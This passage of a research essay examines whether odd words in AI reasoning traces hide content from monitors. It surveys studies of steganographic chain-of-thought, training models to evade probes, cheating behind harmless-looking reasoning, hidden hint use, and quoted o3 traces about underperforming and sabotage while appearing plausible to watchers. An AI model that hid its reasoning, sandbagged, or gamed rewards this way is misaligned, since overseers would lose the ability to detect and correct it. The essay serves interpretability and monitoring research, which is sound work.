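A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this is a very small divergence. Westphal and colleagues present it as roughly the divergence needed to hide ten bits per token, which seems much too low. Ten bits have 1,024 equally likely values, and the second most likely word can represent only one of them, so the model would usually have to promote a far less likely word. The example is more reasonable for one bit per token, the rate in their experiments. Half the time the most likely word would already represent the right bit, so the average divergence would be about 0.013 nats.

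Their fine-tuned models changed by more than this minimum, but they judge the changes typical of heavy fine-tuning. The effects were clearer on ordinary benchmarks, where models trained only to hide secrets lost an average of 9 to 33 percentage points across four tests of knowledge and common sense. With a quarter of ordinary data mixed in, the LoRA versions lost only about 3 to 7 points. A loss that small could have many causes, so it wouldn't be evidence of a hidden message either.

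### Cheating behind harmless reasoning

In these experiments, researchers chose the code and taught it to the model. A more realistic test would use a model that learned to hide content because the reward encouraged it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed that another language model could catch OpenAI's o3-mini cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning. But penalising a model whenever its reasoning looks suspicious may teach it to write innocent-looking reasoning and cheat anyway.

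*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced this outcome in open models by rewarding them both for completing a task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. One setting used short programming problems that the models could solve honestly. The other used a puzzle called Largest Island, where cheating was the only way to earn the reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while still cheating. Linear probes on the residual stream at the reasoning tokens still caught a large share of the cheating (high recall).

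The study's abstract gives no recall figure or false-positive rate and doesn't describe how the researchers trained the probes. Recall alone is weak evidence, because a probe that flagged every trace would catch all the cheating. The programming problems are a better test than Largest Island because they allow honest and dishonest solutions to the same kind of task. On Largest Island, a model that has learned to earn the reward will rarely behave honestly, so a probe could do well just by recognising the puzzle.

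It also matters when the probe was trained. A probe trained on the final model shows that the model's activations distinguish cheating from honest work. If a probe was trained before the reasoning began to look harmless and stayed accurate afterwards, that would show that the model had kept the same representation of cheating while changing its words. The second result would be more useful to an investigator, who may have labelled examples only from the earlier period.

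The study also reports that cheating made the model's activations during its reasoning less closely related to those during its answer. A probe trained on the answer might therefore fail on the reasoning, so researchers should train and test probes for odd words on the reasoning.

This experiment is closer to the "scoreboard" example than to the "marinade" one, because the monitor punished suspicious language and so gave the models a reason to choose words that wouldn't attract attention.

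### Leaving out what influenced the answer

A trace can also mislead by omitting something. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma model to use hints in multiple-choice questions without saying so. It scored 98% with the hints and 38% without them, but never mentioned them and made up plausible reasoning instead. Removing the hints was enough to show, without a probe, that the model relied on them, but this test works only if the investigator knows what to remove.

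Singhal and Kumar looked for anomalies in the fine-tuned model using transcoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features. They used transcoders trained on the original model, which avoids the blind spot that Bersia and Gaintseva found in oracles trained on the model under study. But because these transcoders were made for the original model, they may also flag harmless changes.

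*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports that linear directions in the middle and later layers partly distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning. Steering along these directions recovered up to 46% of monitorability with side effects below 5%. These figures measure the effect of steering, not how reliably a probe would detect an omission.

Steering could have made models mention hints more often by making them use hints more often. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) checked for this in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. When steering made a model acknowledge hints more often, its overall use of hints stayed roughly the same, and it used them without saying so less often. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a direction learned from one type of hint worked about as well on another.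 This makes it more plausible that the direction affects disclosure itself. Researchers could try such steering just before an odd word to see whether the model writes something more explicit instead.

Probes can often detect a model's answer before the text states it, even when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) concludes from probes and steering that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Boppana and colleagues call the text that follows such an early decision "performative". They also found that backtracking and "aha" moments occur almost exclusively in responses where the probes show a large change in the model's expected answer, so not all of the text is performative. If a probe at "marinade" reveals the answer early, the investigator should therefore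 check how early probes reveal it in traces written in ordinary English.

### Training against the probe

If developers punish a model whenever a probe detects hidden content, the model may stop hiding content or learn to hide it from the probe. OpenAI warns in its study of metagaming that training against either the reasoning trace or probes could make a model better at avoiding detection.

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to leak a secret in fluent text and tested two probes on them, a linear one and a small neural network. They then trained the models further to preserve the hidden message while making it harder for linear probes to recover. They refitted the linear probes regularly so that a model couldn't succeed by evading one fixed probe, and used the neural probe only for testing.

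| Model | Flagged before evasion training | Flagged afterwards | Secrets recovered exactly with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | By both probes | By neither | 40.0% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | By the linear probe | By neither | 52.5% → 72.7% |
| Ministral-8B | By both probes | By neither | 61.5% → 79.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | By the neural probe | By neither | 51.5% → 68.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | By both probes | By neither | 37.5% → 58.2% |

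The models evaded the neural probe although they had trained only against linear ones. Widening the neural probe usually didn't help it detect the hidden content, except for Phi-4 at very large widths. The hidden message also became more reliable, perhaps partly because the researchers had deliberately stopped the first stage of training early. Evasion reduced general ability only a little, with the average loss on six benchmarks rising from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points.

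The detection rule made evasion easier. The researchers set each layer's threshold so that the base model would exceed it 5% of the time, and flagged a model only if it exceeded the threshold at every layer they tracked. They chose this strict rule to avoid flagging harmless models, but a model could escape it by staying below the threshold at a single layer. The signal did fall at other layers too. Like the earlier study, this one had no harmlessly fine-tuned models for comparison, so the false-positive rate for such models is unknown.

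Westphal and colleagues then recovered the signal without changing the probes. They argue that a model can evade detection by mixing the secret with harmless variation in prompt phrasing, so that neither part alone reveals the secret. In the earlier odd-sum example, one sub-result alone reveals nothing about the answer, but it determines the answer if the other sub-result never changes. Keeping the phrasing constant should therefore make the secret easier to recover.

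The researchers tested this with 2,000 requests that all followed one template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", then repeated the test with two other templates. Both probes again separated all five models from their base models, and the five models still transmitted their secrets about as accurately as before. The base models were still essential as a control, because when the researchers kept the whole prompt the same and varied only the secret, even a base model's activations contained a lot of information about it.

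This result is useful, but the models had not trained against the narrower prompts, and another round of training might defeat that test too. Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single scenario and that the evasion and the recovery might each fail in others. For odd words, a similar test would use many problems with identical wording and different numbers. If a probe detected content at "marinade" only on those problems, its failure on a varied set would be weak evidence that the word hid nothing.

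The evasion training also put unusually direct pressure on the model, because each update was based on a calculation of how changing the model would affect the probes' success. Only discarding flagged traces would give the model much less information about how to avoid detection. The objection is therefore strong against using a probe as a training signal, but weaker against using one to audit a model after training. It would apply to the study of o3's existing vocabulary only if probes had been used in o3's training.

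In a test of whether OpenAI's o3 would falsify logs, the share of traces with metagaming fell from 54.9% late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. A probe kept out of training could help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI is working on ways to do so, and is using reasoning that people can still read to validate new detection methods.

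Researchers could then train a probe on the earlier checkpoint, using its written reasoning to label the examples, and use the probe to detect the same thoughts in the released model. They would first need to check that the probe works on traces without words such as "watchers" or "reward", because it might have learned only to recognise the vocabulary that later disappeared.

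## Telling compression from concealment

Suppose a probe passes every control and finds an intermediate result in the activations at the word "marinade", and patching shows that the model uses that result. The model may have written "marinade" because it is convenient shorthand, or because stating the result plainly would have attracted a monitor's attention. The activations, and therefore the probe's accuracy, could be the same in both cases. To tell shorthand from a secret code, researchers also need evidence about why the model uses the word.

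### Signs of concealment

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) call a trace steganographic if a given monitor can't detect the reasoning and the model relies on the specific tokens. The second condition excludes by-products and extra computation, for which almost any token would work. But neither condition depends on purpose, so a shorthand that only the model understands would meet both.

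Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, add that steganographic text must look as though it is about something else. They call reasoning "encoded" if it is illegible but not disguised. "Marinade" in a chemistry question is too conspicuous to be more than encoded reasoning, and "scoreboard" would be a better disguise. But a conspicuous word can still keep its content from a reader, so its oddness doesn't settle whether it is compression or concealment.

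The content behind the odd words is a first clue to whether a model is compressing or concealing. A model has little reason to hide that an intermediate result is 12, but it has a reason to hide a decision to fake a test result, because a monitor would flag it. In o3's reasoning, the incriminating content is often in plain English right beside the odd words. In one trace that 1a3orn quotes, "we intentionally underperformed" appears shortly before the loops of "vantage" and "disclaim". In another, o3 discusses how to "sabotage" a task and still "appear plausible to watchers". If o3 were using odd words to hide its plans, it would presumably have hidden these first.

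Researchers can also check whether odd wording increases when the prompt suggests that someone will read the model's reasoning. 1a3orn's comparison of science questions with alignment tests is only an indirect check, because the two sets differ in many other ways. A better check would give the model the same tasks with and without a sentence saying that a person will read its reasoning.

Comparing two different models is less informative than comparing one model under two conditions. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) studied a model organism alongside the original model, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. On three tests, the model organism's reasoning revealed less than the original's even without an instruction to hide anything. It seemed to complete side tasks without mentioning them, and shorter traces didn't fully explain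 the difference. Telling the model organism to hide its reasoning often reduced its monitorability to near zero. Only this second comparison, within the same model, shows wording that changes in response to a reason to hide.

A third sign is whether the word keeps one meaning. If "marinade" marks an abandoned approach in both chemistry and coding, a researcher could put it in a glossary. This consistency is good evidence that the word has content but weak evidence of its purpose, because a model needs some regularity to use either shorthand or a secret code. A meaning that shifts with context isn't necessarily suspicious, since ordinary words like "it" do the same.

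Testing whether other models can learn to read the wording also gives ambiguous evidence. Sullivan and Koller's RLVR models became harder for one another to read, although nothing in their training rewarded hiding, so a model's failure to read a trace is weak evidence of concealment. A model's success is more useful evidence, because a code that any model can learn from a few examples would be a poor way to hide anything for long.

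### When training penalises plain wording

The training history can show whether training discouraged the model from using plain words. Skaf and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward small models for correct answers and penalise them for using certain words in their reasoning. The tasks were multiplication, tracking a coin through a series of flips, and answering questions about what characters in a story believe. The models learned to use substitutes for the penalised words and otherwise reasoned much as before. In the story task, they also replaced names that had never appeared in training.

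For the coin task, Skaf and colleagues checked that the model relied on its substitutes. They started its reasoning with a fixed substitute for one side of the coin, whatever the true result of the first flip. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, roughly as expected if the model relied on a substitute that was right half the time. Accuracy stayed at 98% when they used the same opening without the substitute.

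Nobody told the models to hide anything. The penalty alone produced wording that kept content from the monitor, so concealment in this sense doesn't require a plan to deceive. The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often. The models had 3 to 7 billion parameters, the monitor only searched for particular strings, and just one of the three final coin runs succeeded in the time allowed. Schulz and colleagues also note that the reasoning remained legible. A person could probably have worked out most of the substitutes.

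A commenter on 1a3orn's post noted in 2025 that OpenAI says it doesn't train against the chain of thought, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they do. If OpenAI's account is right, o3 had no direct incentive to replace plain words, so the odd vocabulary that appeared before safety training is more likely to be compression or a by-product than concealment. This inference is weaker for later vocabulary, because o3's safety training applied supervised fine-tuning to its traces.

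Developers should also look for less obvious penalties, such as a reward for polite or tidy reasoning. Skaf and colleagues worry that a model penalised for something as trivial as profanity could learn a general habit of substitution and later use it for something serious. Their result on unseen names makes this more plausible, but they did not test whether the habit spreads to more dangerous content.

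### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much more a reasoning trace helps a reader who knows the code than one who doesn't. The Receiver knows the code and is normally the model that wrote the trace. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt a task with and without the trace and have to answer immediately.

Their measure extends usable information, which scores a reader's probabilities, to any score u that matters for the task. Let X be the task, Z the trace, Y the right answer and V the set of ways in which a reader is able to answer. The best average score the reader can achieve without the trace is

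U_V(Y | X) = sup_{d ∈ V} E[ u(Y, d[X]) ]

where d is one way of answering and the supremum picks out the highest average that the set can reach or approach. The trace's value to that reader is the improvement it allows:

I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

If u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is simply the increase in accuracy. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' improvements, which Anwar and colleagues also express as a share of the Receiver's:

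Δ = I_Receiver − I_Sentinel

Δ̃ = Δ / I_Receiver

In an invented example, both readers have to say whether a number is even, and both score 50% without the trace. With it, the Receiver scores 90% and the Sentinel 60%. The Receiver improves by 40 points and the Sentinel by 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing that by the Receiver's 40 gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the Sentinel's improvement is three quarters smaller than the Receiver's.

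The calculation requires running both models on the trace, but not reading their activations. OpenAI could therefore measure the gap for o3, but outsiders can only measure how much published excerpts help a Sentinel.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models with known codes. On the coin task, they trained one model to reason in plain words, one to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and one to use two codewords for each side. The two-codeword model's traces raised its own accuracy by 52 points but the plain model's by only about 4, for a normalised gap of 0.92. The same traces raised the Sun-and-Moon model's accuracy by 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29. When the same model played both roles, the gap was about zero.

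When a Sentinel had more time to reason about the trace, the gap also shrank and the Sentinel worked out the codewords more often. But a newer model isn't always a better Sentinel. When a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote in a cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 missed less than those based on GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share habits, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards interfered.

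The result also depends on the task. In one test, they applied ROT-13 to the words of a trace but left the numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the readers had to predict the answer, but rose sharply when they had to detect remarks about being tested. A small gap on science questions would therefore be little evidence about whether the word "watchers" in o3's reasoning hides thoughts about oversight.

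### A gap without concealment, and concealment without a gap

The steganographic gap doesn't distinguish intentional hiding from illegibility. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" interchangeably, so they count any trace as steganographic if it helps the model that wrote it more than it helps the Sentinel. Shorthand that a model developed through RLVR could produce a large gap even if the model had never encountered a monitor.

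A weak Sentinel can produce a gap by itself, as Anwar and colleagues show with a simple example. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the signal is Y plus standard normal noise. A Receiver that guesses 1 whenever the signal exceeds ½ is right 69% of the time, while a Sentinel that always guesses 1 is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points, though the signal contains no code. They reply that such a result correctly exposes an unsuitable Sentinel. That is fair, but with an unknown vocabulary it may be hard to tell an unsuitable Sentinel from a private code. Measuring the gap on the model's ordinary English traces would help, because a Sentinel that falls behind there is too weak.

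Extra computation could also produce a misleading gap. Filler contains no information about the answer, yet it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy by 18 points on one of Brauer and colleagues' tasks. If the Sentinel gained nothing from the same filler, all 18 points would count as a gap, and the normalised gap would be 1. Researchers could check for this by replacing the trace with dots and measuring the gap again.

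Anwar and colleagues' version of the loan-application experiment shows that the opposite error is also possible. This time the lender always rejected English applicants and always accepted Welsh ones, and the researchers directly rewarded the model for a matching tone. The trained model and its base model both predicted the loan decision from the summaries with 88% accuracy. The normalised gap was −1 because the base model started from a lower accuracy and so gained twice as much from the summaries as the trained model did.

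Anwar and colleagues conclude that this wording is public, and so not steganographic. Yet the tone replaced words that the training punished, so it still hid nationality from a monitor that looked for explicit mentions. Neither model could identify nationality from the summary, so the gap there was also zero. But anyone who knew the lender's rule could have inferred from the predicted decision whether an applicant was English or Welsh. The zero may therefore reflect the models' failure to use the information rather than its absence.

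Anwar and colleagues also prove that, for any finite list of tasks, there can be a hidden message that produces no gap on any of them. A message might also be useful only when combined with a fact the auditor left out, such as whether the model is being tested. A zero gap therefore rules out hidden help only for the tasks and conditions the auditor tried.

### How well models can hide their reasoning

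Concealment is a less likely explanation if models are bad at it. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 28 models could hide a sequence of numbers in the wording of an answer to an everyday question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, encoding 92% of the numbers correctly for four-digit sequences but only 29% for 16-digit ones. In 83 attempts to hide the working for a mathematics problem, no model both solved the problem and hid the solution correctly.

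A later version of *NEST* covers 34 models and adds a comparison with meaningless filler. On every family of reasoning tasks, every model did worse when it tried to hide its reasoning than when it wrote filler. The best models could hide short sequences they didn't have to calculate, so the difficulty seems to be calculating and hiding at the same time.

Tests that rely on prompting may underestimate what models could learn through training, so Schulz and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The models readily learned to hide a given message and to reason in an obvious code, but learning to reason inside innocent-looking text was much harder. With supervised fine-tuning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as learning to hide a message, and some models never learned it within the limits of the experiment.

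The exception was a task in which the model tries different ways of packing a knapsack. Many of its choices are arbitrary, so they can carry a hidden calculation without making the answer worse. GPT-5.5 did this from examples alone, with 92% accuracy on the hidden task compared with 46% when it had to answer directly. A large Qwen model, which had the code in its prompt, learned to use it from a reward for the final result alone. When the researchers corrupted one hidden value beyond the first few steps, successful models either carried the error forward or lost track, which is good evidence that they were using the hidden text to calculate.

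Given these results, it would not be surprising if RLVR produced an obvious private code, but there is less reason to expect a well-disguised one. The results also suggest that anyone looking for concealed reasoning should examine arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code, at least as closely as words like "marinade". This reassurance about disguised codes may not last, because Schulz and colleagues ran their prompting tests in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra can control the form of its reasoning much better than earlier OpenAI models.

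### Whether activations can reveal intent

Some researchers hope to read a model's purpose directly from its activations. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) presents this approach as promising based on the idea that traces of a model's true intent remain in its internal states even when its output misleads.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, report a result in favour of probing. They had copies of Gemma-3-12B play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. They told some players to deceive, and reversed 10% of all moves at random. In rounds where a deceptive player had promised to cooperate, a probe perfectly separated planned betrayals from cooperative moves that had been randomly reversed (an AUROC of 1.00). A classifier based on word counts from the player's private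 reasoning scored 0.50, no better than chance, and another based on the state of the game scored 0.76.

The result shows that activations can reveal a choice that a simple reading of the trace misses. It is weaker evidence about intent, because the researchers knew the motive from having put it in the prompt. Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were reversed cooperative moves, and a word counter is a poor substitute for a careful reader. More importantly, the researchers recorded the activations at the token where the player declared its move, so the probe may have just detected the move the model was about to announce.

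*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) interprets a similar finding more cautiously. Activations before a decision helped to predict deceptive behaviour, but the paper does not treat them as direct evidence of intent because the labels came from what the model did. Smith and colleagues add that probing would be easiest if models had a "deception" feature that had to activate whenever they deceived. If different kinds of deception use different mechanisms, a probe trained on one kind may miss another.

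The sceptics seem right about probes that only predict a label, but activations could provide better evidence if researchers changed whether the model expects a reader. They could find a direction that represents someone reading the trace, suppress it just before an odd word, and see whether the model writes a plain word instead. They would also need to suppress a random direction equally strongly as a control. If plain words returned mainly for content that a monitor would flag, the odd wording would depend on the expected reader. The model might still be choosing odd words automatically rather than deliberately, but anyone monitoring it would have almost as much reason to worry.

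### Combining the tests

The table below shows what each explanation predicts. Within a column, the same letter means the same predicted result. The text baseline is a strong reader that has studied labelled examples, and the base model is the checkpoint from before RLVR.

| Explanation | Text baseline | Probe at the odd word | Patching at the odd word | Base-model comparison | Response to monitoring |
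|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | Reader learns nothing from the word (A) | No better than at ordinary words | Outcome stays the same | Neither model benefits from the word | No change (A) |
| Extra computation | Reader learns nothing from the word (A) | Better than at ordinary words (A) | Outcome changes (A) | Trained model may benefit more (A) | No change (A) |
| Compression | Reader learns what the word means (B) | Better than at ordinary words (A) | Outcome changes (A) | Trained model benefits more (A) | No change (A), or fewer odd words |
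| Concealment | Reader learns what the word means, if the code is simple (B) | Better than at ordinary words (A) | Outcome changes (A) | Trained model benefits more (A) | Odd words replace plain ones that a monitor would flag |

Compression and concealment differ only in the last column, and that difference may not be reliable. A model that always behaves as if it is being observed might conceal content without changing its wording when told about a reader. Shorthand might also become less common under observation if the model writes more carefully for an audience.

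This example and its numbers are invented. A coding agent sometimes passes its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. Its traces often contain "marinade" or "vantage" shortly before it writes the code, and researchers want to know whether the choice of word records a decision to cheat. They collect 400 traces that contain one of the two words, half from runs in which the agent cheats.

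A strong language model that reads the prompt and the trace up to the odd word predicts cheating with 55% accuracy. After studying labelled examples from other tasks, it reaches 84%, because it learns that "marinade" usually precedes cheating. This is evidence against the odd word being a by-product or a source of extra computation, since in either case the choice of word should carry no information.

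A probe at the odd word scores 86%, compared with 61% at the ordinary word just before it. The researchers then copy the activations at "marinade" to the position of "vantage" in honest runs on the same tasks. The agent cheats in 31% of these runs, compared with 4% when the copied activations come from an ordinary word. These results rule out the by-product explanation but are consistent with any of the other three.

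In the base-model comparison, both models predict whether the code will be honest. Reading the trace raises the trained model's accuracy from 50% to 82% and the earlier checkpoint's from 50% to 56%. The steganographic gap is 26 points, or 0.81 after normalisation. When the researchers replace the odd word with a dot, the trained model's accuracy falls to 58%, so most of the benefit came from the word. The evidence for a private code is now strong, but the agent could still be using "marinade" as shorthand for a familiar trick.

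The researchers next run the agent on new tasks and, in half of the runs, tell it that a reviewer will read its reasoning. The agent cheats equally often in both conditions. In a sample of 200 cheating traces from each condition, "marinade" appears in 22% of the traces without the warning and 41% of those with it, a difference of 19 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 28).

This result favours concealment, but "marinade" might instead be shorthand for the risk of getting caught, in which case a warning about a reviewer would also make the agent use it more. The researchers therefore also count plain statements of the plan, such as "just return the expected value". If these fall from 58% to 30% of cheating traces, the agent seems to be replacing plain words with odd ones when it expects a reader. If they stay at 58%, the agent is probably adding "marinade" without hiding the plan, since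 the reviewer could still read it in plain English.

If "marinade" had instead risen only from 22% to 24%, the interval would have run from −6 to 10 points. That result would be consistent with compression, but also with a code that the agent uses whether or not anyone warns it. The researchers would then need to check the training history to see whether the agent ever lost reward for describing its cheating in plain words.
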